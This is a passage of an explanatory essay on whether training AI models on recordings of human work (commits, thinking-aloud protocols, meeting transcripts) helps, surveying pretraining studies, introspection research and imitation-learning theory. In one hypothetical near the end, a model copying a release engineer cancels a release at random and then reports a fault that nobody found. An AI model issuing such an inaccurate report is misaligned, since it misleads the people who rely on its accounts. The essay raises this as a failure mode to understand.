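Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up at Microsoft in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents followed by machine-written thoughts. Because the thoughts used up tokens, the second model trained on only about a third as many documents. It still averaged 43.9 over five tests, against 26.2 for the plain model, and scored 50.1 against 19.2 on GSM8K. When they limited the original text to 10 billion tokens, the plain model had to train on it repeatedly and its progress stalled or slowed, while the model with thoughts kept improving.

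This gain is far larger than any in the experiments on code, but the thoughts here are a reader's rather than the author's, because the prompt asked for the thinking of an expert analysing the document. They aren't meant to describe how the document was written. If a reader's commentary helps this much, a gain from inserted thoughts is weak evidence that a model has recovered anything about how people produced the text. The gain may only mean that explained text is easier to learn from.

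A stronger model may again explain part of the gain. The thoughts came from Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on far more text than either of the new models. But in a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote more useful thoughts on most tests than one with 7 billion. Both had learned their style of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had acquired it mainly through reinforcement learning.

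The gain also depended on what a model had already learned. Wang and colleagues trained existing models on an extra 100 billion tokens of text with added thoughts, then fine-tuned them in the same way as the comparison models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 5.8 to 18.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 50.5 to 57.5 per cent, but its score did not change on one programming test and fell three points on another mathematics competition. The researchers suspect that Llama gained more because it had seen less reasoning-heavy text before. If they are right, the leading models would gain less, because their developers already train them on enormous amounts of machine-written reasoning. Developers have nevertheless kept using the technique. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes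 a procedure in which a teacher model inserts thoughts into pretraining text as an early stage of teaching a model to reason.

### Records that programmers really left

Open-source programmers record a good deal of their process in public, including commits, bug reports and arguments over proposed changes. Two projects have trained models on these records on a large scale, but neither published the comparison that would settle whether training on the process beats training on the product.

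The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of programming models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. Some of their training examples combine a repository at one moment, the changes made over a stretch of development, and the repository afterwards. The starting points come from between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through a project's history, to avoid the unsettled early days and the scattered small fixes near the end. The team reports that this "flow of commits" is better for learning to plan tasks than finished files, but gives no scores for that comparison. The best 40-billion-parameter model solved 76.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from GitHub. Its training also included agent trajectories, reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the commits contributed to that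 score.

For *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected about 11 million pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, together with its commits, discussion and reviewers' comments. In a side experiment, they turned these into dialogues and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them for 500 billion tokens. The model read the code, the bug report and the comments, and had to predict the programmers' descriptions and each round of commits. After fine-tuning, it solved 31.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the 30.2 per cent solved by another team's 72-billion-parameter model, although the two used different supporting software.

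This experiment used far more genuine human process data than any of the others, and the result is impressive for such a small model. But it had no comparison model trained on the same code as finished files. The last part of the training also mixed in machine-written examples of locating and fixing bugs, and the model lost some of its general ability.

*SWE-RL* compares, in its main experiment, two ways of getting reasoning steps from the same pull requests. Both started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For imitation, the model saw the accepted fix for each bug and wrote out reasoning and a repair, and a copy of the model was trained on these examples along with general material. For reinforcement learning, another copy reasoned through each bug to its own repair and was scored on how closely that repair matched the accepted fix. Given the right files, the imitation copy fixed 29.6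 per cent of the bugs and the reinforcement learning copy fixed 34.8 per cent. The original model fixed 5.4 per cent, largely because only 12 per cent of its answers were in the required format.

For each of the practising copy's tasks, people contributed only a problem (the bug report and existing code) and a product (the accepted fix), although Wei and colleagues present this as learning from the whole life of a piece of software. The steps in between came from the model's own attempts. They worked better than steps written with the answer in view, though the training method also differed.

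### Human steps against machine-made ones

The case for recording people needs an experiment that compares training on recorded steps with training on invented ones. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It uses data from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to program, which kept every version of a program that a student ran. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in three ways: on the real sequences of versions, on artificial sequences that build up each final program by small additions, and on the final programs alone. They then asked each model to write what a particular student would write for a particular assignment.

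The models were tested on students and assignments that had each appeared in training, but not together. The model trained on real sequences wrote final programs closer to the students' own than the model trained on artificial sequences did. Its programs were about as close as those of the model trained on final programs alone, and more varied. With a larger model of 1 billion parameters and equal amounts of text, training on real sequences gave a similarity score of 0.284, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.262 for training on final programs. For students who were not in the training data, the scores were 0.276 and 0.246.

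The clearest difference was in backtracking, where a student makes a change that leads away from their final program. Models trained on real sequences predicted, to some extent, when this would happen. The artificial sequences contain no backtracking, so a model can't learn it from them.

This shows that recordings can contain something that a mechanical reconstruction leaves out, but not that training on them makes a model a better programmer. Ross and colleagues wanted to model students, so a model that faithfully repeats a beginner's mistakes does well on their tests. Human records have an advantage when the goal is to predict humans. The artificial sequences were also the simple kind, without the explanations that Qwen wrote for Zeng and colleagues.

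None of these teams ran the experiment that would matter most to a company deciding whether to record its staff. It would start with projects whose development was recorded, including messages and failed attempts. A strong model would invent a history for each finished project without seeing the recording. One copy of another model would train on the recordings and a second copy on an equal amount of invented history, and the researchers would test both on new work from start to finish. If the copy trained on recordings did clearly better, the recordings would contain something useful that the strong model couldn't work out. If the two copies did equally well, recording people would be a waste of money, at least for the skills tested.

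For now, the modest claim that training on steps helps has fairly good support, but the same results make it harder to argue that the steps have to come from people. Invented steps may be a poor substitute for recorded ones, in which case their small gains are weak evidence of what real steps would do. But invented steps also come with an explanation for every move and leave out the long detours of real work, so it isn't obvious that real recordings would be easier to learn from.

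These experiments barely test the kind of work people want to record. The tests were mostly short programs, mathematics and finding things in long documents, where missing steps are relatively easy to infer, and none involved a colleague who objects or a customer who changes their mind. The largest model in any of the controlled comparisons between finished work and added steps also had only 14 billion parameters.

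## Can a recording capture the reasons behind a decision?

Even if a company recorded every screen, message and meeting, the record would lack the thinking that directed the work, except where somebody said it aloud. The company could ask staff to talk while they work, but this would capture their real reasons only if people can report their thinking accurately. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they can, and the question mattered to the first attempt to build a general problem solver in software.

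### Programs built from people thinking aloud

In the early 1950s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, ran a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station. Crews watched simulated radar and decided whether to send up planes. The laboratory taped every phone call between crew members and studied the tapes to see how the crews made decisions. Laird and Rosenbloom (*In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992) regard these tapes as a forerunner of the method that Allen Newell, who worked in the laboratory, later used with Herbert Simon to study problem solving.

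In that method, a person talks continuously while solving a problem, and researchers use the transcript, called a protocol, to work out what the person was doing at each step. Newell and Simon gave students expressions in symbolic logic and asked them to turn each one into a target expression using a set of rules. The students tended to compare what they had with what they wanted, pick out a difference, and look for a rule that would reduce it. If the rule didn't fit yet, making it fit became a smaller problem to solve first. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. Their everyday example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car's battery is dead, so the parent first has to find a new one.

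With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they built this habit into a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), and compared its steps with the students' transcripts. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had proved its first theorem in August 1956 using methods that worked only for logic. They wanted GPS to model how people behave across many kinds of task.

GPS also used means-ends analysis on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and on some integration problems in calculus. But the knowledge it needed about each task did not carry over. For every new kind of problem, a person had to write down the possible moves, the differences worth noticing, and which moves reduced which differences. The logic transcripts did not help with integration. Protocols also inspired models of office work. A lecture slide titled *Newell and Simon (1956) reintroduced introspection* lists models of a department-store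 manager, a clerk and a production scheduler, but these were models of particular jobs.

This history is only weak evidence against training on process records today. Newell and Simon studied the transcripts and wrote the program by hand. A language model could learn from millions of transcripts, and would already know much about calculus and department stores from pretraining. The history does suggest that people who talk through one kind of problem reveal a general strategy, but little of what they would need to know for another kind.

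### What people can report

Newell and Simon's method assumes that what people say matches what they think. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended that assumption within limits. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, and the person can report them directly. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might start with "7 times 45", carry a 3 and reach an intermediate result of 315, and could report each step. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers the answer and has no steps to report.

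The model predicts that reports are most reliable when people talk during the task or immediately afterwards, and when they report particular thoughts instead of explaining or generalising. The question also matters, because someone asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can answer yes without remembering anything. It is much better evidence that they used X if they mention it unprompted while working.

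Some of Ericsson and Simon's best evidence comes from an experiment that had seemed to show the opposite. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people put 71.8 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48.4 per cent of the time. They seemed to know something that they couldn't say. But a person who has no idea of the rule still has an even chance of picking the right pile. If people know the answer for a share k of the cards and guess the rest, the share they get right is

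k + (1 − k)/2

Setting this equal to 71.8 per cent gives a k of 43.6 per cent, which is close to the share of correct rules. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963 and compared each placement with the rule the person had just stated. The placement contradicted the rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

This is strong evidence that people can report a simple rule while they are deliberately applying it. But few decisions at work are that simple, and asking people to explain themselves can change what they do. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, clinical psychologists judged two series of profiles. During the second, some had to talk through their judgements and answer questions. They took two or three times as long as those who worked in silence, and they seem to have weighed the evidence differently than in the first series.

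In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did, but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Speaking in any form tended to slow people down. So if a company makes its staff justify every step, it will record a slower and perhaps more careful way of working than usual. A developer might prefer that as training data, but it wouldn't show how the staff normally work.

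### Reasons that people make up

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own choices. In one study from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

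In a more elaborate experiment, Nisbett and Bellows had women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how much each of the five had influenced each rating. The experimenters could calculate the real influence by comparing ratings across the different versions.

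The readers' accounts matched the real effects almost perfectly for intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), but were a poor guide for the other three ratings (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Other people, who never saw the file, guessed each factor's effect from a short description. For every rating, their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' accounts, and they made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they often work out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than remembering what did.

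If people's explanations contain only what an outsider would guess, that is a worse problem for training data than simple inaccuracy. A language model can probably write such explanations already, so the company gains nothing by recording them.

Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the applicant experiment found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. Ericsson and Simon objected that the questions required readers to remember how their judgement differed from that of somebody who had read another version, a comparison they had never made. In other studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, experimenters waited too long before asking, or asked people how they would have behaved in different circumstances.

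Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than it seems. They accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what Ericsson and Simon trust people to report. An engineer who says "I'm checking the payment logs" is probably right, but may be guessing when explaining a month later why the team chose a particular design.

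Better questions probably wouldn't have helped the shoppers explain their choices. If they never thought about where the stockings lay, they wouldn't have mentioned it while thinking aloud either. But a video of the table would have shown the position of every pair, and anyone who counted enough choices could have found the effect of position without asking the shoppers why they chose as they did.

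### What experts cannot put into words

Builders of expert systems ran into similar trouble in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as which organism to suspect from a patient's symptoms and test results. A knowledge engineer would ask the specialist how they worked, write the rules, run the program on some cases and return to the specialist with its mistakes. This could work in a narrow field. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended drugs for serious infections, and in a blind test on ten meningitis cases, outside specialists rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own experts. But getting the rules out of people was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these programs, called it the field's critical bottleneck, and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

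In Ericsson and Simon's model, people who practice a task stop holding its intermediate steps in short-term memory. They compare this to compiling a program, which typically makes it about ten times as fast but hides its intermediate results. A novice can therefore sometimes report steps that an expert can't, and the people whose skills are most worth recording may be the least able to explain them. Asking "How do you do this?" also invites a general theory of the work. It is safer to ask about one occasion, as researchers did when they asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time they had felt acute vertigo.

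Polanyi, whom the sociologist Harry Collins credits with introducing the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that interviewing people could not capture some of their skills. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. To stay up, a cyclist steers into a series of curves, and for a given lean, the curve's sharpness must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

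In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in physics. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser in 1970, and in 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. They had journal articles and internal reports, but nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or people had moved between them. Another British group, not among the seven, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser but gave up when they couldn't get it to work.

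Part of the reason was ordinary secrecy rather than tacit knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

But Collins also found that the builders themselves didn't know what mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised only through previous experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of two electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossibly hard. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked perfectly well.

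A video of a working laser would have shown the transformer and the electrodes, but not which of them had to be right for the laser to work. Records of many lasers, including ones that failed, could have shown this.

The study covers a few laboratories working on a new device, and Collins allowed that somebody might yet build one from published sources. By the time he wrote, an article had appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it, but had first phoned the people who wrote it to ask whether the measurements were correct.

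### What a meeting transcript leaves out

Suppose the managers of a chain of bakeries meet to choose a new flour supplier. According to the transcript, they compare two offers for half an hour and pick the second because it will be cheaper over three years. The transcript doesn't show that the purchasing manager and the finance director had settled on that offer over lunch the day before. Nobody mentions a third supplier, because everyone remembers that it failed to deliver two winters ago. The head baker says "fine" in a tone the others take as a warning, so they ask for a shorter contract.

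A model trained on this transcript might learn that bakeries choose suppliers by comparing prices, when the comparison may only have justified a choice two people had already made. They needn't have been dishonest. If asked six months later, they will probably say they chose on price and believe it. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time. They also expected people to overlook tone of voice, events that didn't happen, and the order in which they considered the options. The second offer may have benefited from its place in the order, as the stockings on the right did.

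Speech in a meeting is also quite unlike thinking aloud, because people choose their words to persuade or reassure each other. If they know that an AI company will receive the recording, they may hold things back, as Collins's scientists did with their rivals.

A transcript still contains a lot that the signed contract doesn't. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice to trust a thinking-aloud protocol "only for what it positively contains", which also applies to transcripts.

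Sometimes nobody in a meeting understands the work they are discussing. In *Moving off the Map*, Huising (2019) studied employees whose companies had asked them to map how the organisation really operated. According to Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, they found processes whose output nobody used, duplicated effort and semi-official ways of getting things done. One chief executive put his head down on the table when a manager took him through the map, and said it was even worse than he had imagined. Many of the mapmakers had been rising stars, and some became so disillusioned that they left their central jobs for roles in organisational change.

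This is a good argument for recording work instead of relying on official documents. A model trained on a company's manuals would learn the official procedures, while messages and screen recordings would show the workarounds that people actually use. But those records may not show why the workarounds exist. Huising says operations may result from years of "patches, workarounds, political truces, and shadow systems", and the people who agreed a truce may have left long before recording began. One of Mollick's readers compared such arrangements to G. K. Chesterton's fence, which a reformer shouldn't remove before learning why it is there. Mollick himself thinks that AI might be able to ignore the existing process and learn from the quality of the final output.

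### Learning from cases without the rule

A learner can pick up tacit knowledge without anyone stating the rule if it sees enough cases. Nobody can fully explain how they recognise a friend's face or a handwritten 7, but neural networks learn to do both from labelled pictures.

People, too, can learn to recognise a concept and still describe it incorrectly. Ericsson and Simon discuss experiments by Smoke in 1932 in which people learned to pick out examples of an unfamiliar concept. Between 20 and 25 per cent of the successful learners' descriptions of the concept were defective, yet those learners could almost always draw two correct examples.

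Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is more like learning a language or a culture than passing on bits of information. But language is one of the best examples of tacit knowledge that can be learned from records, because people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, and language models learned to use grammar from text. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book, Collins argued that much tacit knowledge belongs to a society, not to individuals, and that this explains how humans can act on an understanding of social context when machines can't. Language models have at least weakened that contrast between humans and machines, since they can often interpret a remark in context without having grown up in any society.

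The reply works when the record contains whatever the expert was responding to, even if the expert couldn't name it. A picture of a face contains the features people use to recognise it, but a transcript of the bakery meeting doesn't cover the lunch. A thousand more transcripts might teach a model that the finance director usually gets her way, but not what she knew about the supplier this time. Such gaps can badly mislead a model that copies people's decisions.

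It also takes enough varied cases to separate the real rule from anything that happens to accompany it. Ericsson and Simon point out that Smoke's learners may have memorised examples or relied on features that tended to accompany the concept, and a neural network can do the same. If the bakery always discusses the cheapest offer last, a model can't distinguish a preference for low prices from a preference for late offers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures, whereas a bakery chain might change its flour supplier once every few years. A language model would need far fewer examples than a network that started from nothing, because it has already learned something about suppliers and contracts, but it would still need examples of managers turning down a cheap offer for a good reason.

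Routine insurance claims are a much easier case. An adjuster works mostly from a file and may decide thousands of similar claims, so a model could learn the adjuster's judgement even if the adjuster can't explain it. A company can make harder decisions more like these claims by recording what people read and discussed beforehand, and by asking them the same day what they had already settled instead of asking months later why they chose it.

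## Can a model learn to decide well by copying people's decisions?

Suppose a model trained on an insurance adjuster's past decisions agrees with the adjuster on 999 of every 1,000 claims. This is excellent if the claims are separate, because a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. But in most work, earlier decisions affect later ones. An engineer's first step determines what the engineer sees at the second, so a model that copies the engineer has to deal with the consequences of its own actions, which may be unlike anything in the recordings of the engineer's work.

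The simplest kind of imitation learning, which researchers call behaviour cloning, ignores this and treats every recorded step as a separate example.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the chance that the copy makes a mistake in a situation the expert would have reached. Each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1. The copy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

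T²ε

Suppose a model copies an expert on a task of 100 steps, with an error rate of 0.001 per step. If each mistake affected only its own step, the model would get 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps wrong on average. In the worst case, though, one mistake puts the model in a situation the expert never faced, and it gets every later step wrong too. The chance of making such a mistake during the task is at most 0.1, and the mistake can spoil at most 100 steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. The task length T enters this bound twice because a longer task has more steps where a mistake can happen and more steps that a mistake can spoil.

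The exact figure is about half that, because a slip in the middle of the task spoils only the second half. The copy completes all 100 steps without a slip about 90.5 per cent of the time. When it slips, it loses 51 steps on average, so the expected loss is 4.9 steps. For a 200-step task, the expected loss is 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

Real agents don't follow this arithmetic closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors at each step are independent a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It describes agents that either do fine or go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A lot depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents overlook their own mistakes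 but recover anyway, because their environment gives them plenty of feedback. Agents that operate ordinary computer programs notice their mistakes but stay stuck because they lack that feedback.

### Corrections on the copy's own path

Recordings of good work contain few recoveries from bad situations, because people who are good at a job seldom get into them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect the missing examples. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

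1. Record the expert and train a copy.
2. Let the copy do the task, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy on everything, and go back to step 2.

For example, a model trained to copy the engineer who fixed the payment bug might edit the wrong file. The engineer may never have made this mistake in the recordings, so the model may have no example of how to recover from it. With DAgger, the engineer looks at the half-edited file and says to undo the change.

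This can replace T²ε with uTε, where ε is the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always limit the damage to three steps, u is 3 and the limit in the example falls from 10 steps to 0.3. The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant and needs more rounds for longer tasks. But if the copy can do something irreversible early on, such as deleting the customer records, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The copy may also find it harder to reach a low ε, since it now has to learn what to do after its own mistakes.

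A company's archive can't supply these corrections, because it records only what people did in the situations they reached. DAgger needs an expert to say what to do in situations that the model's mistakes created.

Developers of language-model agents often avoid this by using another model as the expert. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) confirmed that agents drift further from the expert's data as a task goes on. In its remedy, the student model starts a task and an expert model finishes it, which produces examples of recovery. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports gains from a similar method for software-engineering agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. People are needed to make corrections only for work that no existing model does well enough to teach.

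### When copying does better than feared

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the penalty for longer tasks can be much milder than the T²ε result suggests. That result had made recordings alone look like a poor way to learn long tasks for more than a decade. It holds ε fixed as the task gets longer, but longer recordings also contain more decisions to learn from. If a developer has 500 recordings and each becomes twice as long, the model sees twice as many examples, which might halve ε. T²ε would then double instead of quadrupling.

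Foster and colleagues' proof considers whole recordings instead of single steps. The copy and the expert face the same situations until the copy first departs from what the expert would do, so the expert's recordings are enough to measure the chance that the copy ever departs. If the model trains with the logarithmic penalty that pretraining also uses, the upper limit on this chance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, however long each one is. A departure can't lose more than the whole task is worth, so if a task earns a single score at the end, the upper limit on the loss doesn't grow with the task's length. If every step earns credit, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. When Foster and colleagues trained models to copy software experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the total score stayed level or fell slightly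 as the tasks got longer.

The result has conditions:

- The model must be capable of representing the expert's way of deciding.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
- The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.

Where these conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of questioning the expert can improve on the best guarantee for plain copying without further assumptions. But if the expert's choices are partly random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length of the task. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, also found that when a model can't represent the expert exactly, any next-word training method must amplify its errors at least in proportion to the length. Errors can grow much faster in robots, where the worst-case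 error in continuous movement can double with every step, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026).

So the length of a job doesn't by itself rule out learning it from recordings. Office work most obviously breaks the condition that the expert does the same thing in the same situation. An engineer's actions may be perfectly consistent and still look random if the model's data leaves out what the engineer is reacting to. Similarly, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that how long a robot should act before looking again depended less on compounding errors than on whether the current situation alone was enough to explain the expert's actions.

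### The phone call that nobody recorded

Suppose an engineer decides whether to release each new version of a program. In 1,000 cases, the program's monitoring dashboard looks normal. In 900 of them, the engineer releases the new version. In the other 100, a colleague phones to report a fault, and the engineer cancels the release. The company records the dashboard and the decision but not the call. This is one of many ways in which records omit the reasons for decisions.

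All 1,000 cases look the same to the copy. The lowest average penalty that any model can get from the dashboard alone is about 0.33, and the copy gets it by giving "cancel" a probability of 10 per cent each time. If it then makes decisions at random with those probabilities, it cancels about 100 releases, including about 10 with a fault and about 90 without one.

| Who decides | Faulty releases cancelled, out of 100 | Sound releases cancelled, out of 900 |
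|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 100 | 0 |
| A copy that cancels 10 per cent at random | about 10 | about 90 |
| A copy that always takes the likeliest action | 0 | 0 |
| A rule to cancel everything | 100 | 900 |

The copy has matched the engineer's habits as closely as the record allows, and it is still never the best choice in the table for somebody who can't hear the phone. If letting a fault through costs less than nine times as much as a needless cancellation, releasing everything is cheaper than cancelling at random. If it costs more than nine times as much, cancelling everything is cheaper. (At exactly nine, all three come to the same.)

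A million more cases would only make the copy's estimate of 10 per cent more precise. Keeping only the decisions that turned out well wouldn't help, because all the engineer's decisions turned out well. Even DAgger wouldn't fix the problem, since the engineer's answers would depend on calls that are still missing from the copy's input.

The company could start recording the calls, or it could let the copy send questions to colleagues. A sensible person with only the dashboard would ring a few colleagues before each release, but the recordings contain no examples of this because the engineer had no need to ring anybody. A worker who knows less than the expert may need to do things the expert never does.

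### Braking when the brake light is on

A model that copies people's decisions can also go wrong because the record includes too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's behaviour very well. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to respond to the road and drives well.

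A model that copies an expert can mistake something that merely accompanies an action for its cause, an error called causal confusion. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" demonstrated this in standard control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to what the model could see. In Pong, this made the model better at predicting the expert's actions on recordings it hadn't trained on, but worse at playing.

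They also cite another team's experiment in a realistic driving game. A network given its car's past positions predicted the human demonstrations better than one without them, but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely. This is evidence against judging a copy by how well it predicts people.

Office recordings contain many signs of decisions that have already been made. Suppose an engineer decides to cancel a release and puts up a "release on hold" banner, and the screen recorder takes one more picture before the engineer presses the cancel button. A model trained on these recordings can learn to cancel when the banner is up. When the model is in charge, nobody puts up the banner, so the cue it learned to rely on is missing.

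Finding the real cause requires information beyond the recordings. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any combination of its inputs switched off, then looked for the combination that relied only on true causes. They searched by either asking an expert about situations where the versions disagreed most, or running the versions and scoring the results. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger. Richer recordings can also help, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a person was looking to steer the copy toward what mattered.

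Researchers have found no general fix since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, describes the problem as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. It notes that each known case has needed its own fix, except where developers took the expensive option of asking an expert throughout. In the case it examines, a model can get a perfect imitation score by copying part of its input, so more data can't remove the shortcut.

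### When a copy takes its own actions as evidence

Hidden information causes another problem when a model's input includes its own earlier actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize is, correctly learns that the prize is always in the box the expert opens.

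Now let the model choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. But in its training data, an opened box always contained the prize, so it becomes certain that it has won. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. The model uses

P(θ = a | a) = 1

which is right when the expert chose. When the model itself chose, it should use

P(θ = a | do(a)) = ½

The "do" marks an action that someone took without knowing θ, so the action provides no evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a "self-delusion".

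In a longer example, an expert chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that took its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best settled on the wrong arm in two of three runs of 20 pulls. A model that learned only from the payouts was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

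This happens because an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), so each time the deluded model pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds that the arm is best by six. If the arm then fails to pay, the model divides those odds by three (0.25 against 0.75), so a losing pull still doubles them.

A model that copies the release engineer could go wrong in the same way. In the recordings, people who cancelled a release had heard about a fault, and they usually told the team about it afterward. If the model cancels a release at random, it may then write to the team about a fault that nobody reported.

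Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Their remedy, like DAgger's, is to have the expert say what to do after each of the copy's own actions, but it addresses a different problem. DAgger helps a copy that reaches unfamiliar situations, so a copy that could predict the expert perfectly would gain little from it, whereas self-delusion persists however capable the model is and however much data it has. They argue that, in general, recordings that leave out the hidden factor can't cure self-delusion without some assumption about what that factor might be. The harm is small, though, when what the model observes soon reveals the hidden factor. If the dashboard turned red a minute after every phone call, for example, the engineer's copy would soon be able to tell whether there had been a call.

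### Learning to experiment by watching

Watching can still help a model learn about causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn from recordings how to run experiments, and then run its own to find out the causes.

Researchers built a game with five quantities, A to E, in which some quantities affect others and the links change every round. An expert program first sets each quantity in turn and observes the effect on the others. It is then given a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses those results to choose the best move. The researchers trained a model purely to imitate this program, on rounds in which D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The model ran its own experiments, detected this link despite its absence from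 the training rounds, and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever move had given the highest value.

Another version had ten quantities and a cue marking the five that mattered. The copy also learned to experiment only on those five, including in combinations that were not in its training data.

The exception holds only if the recordings show someone experimenting and what came of it, and if the copy can run its own experiments when it does the job. The expert in the game with five quantities also has no private knowledge. It learns how the quantities are linked through experiments that are all in the recording, whereas the expert with the boxes knew the answer from the start. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. If the release engineer's recordings had shown people phoning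 others for reports of faults before deciding, a copy could have learned to do the same.

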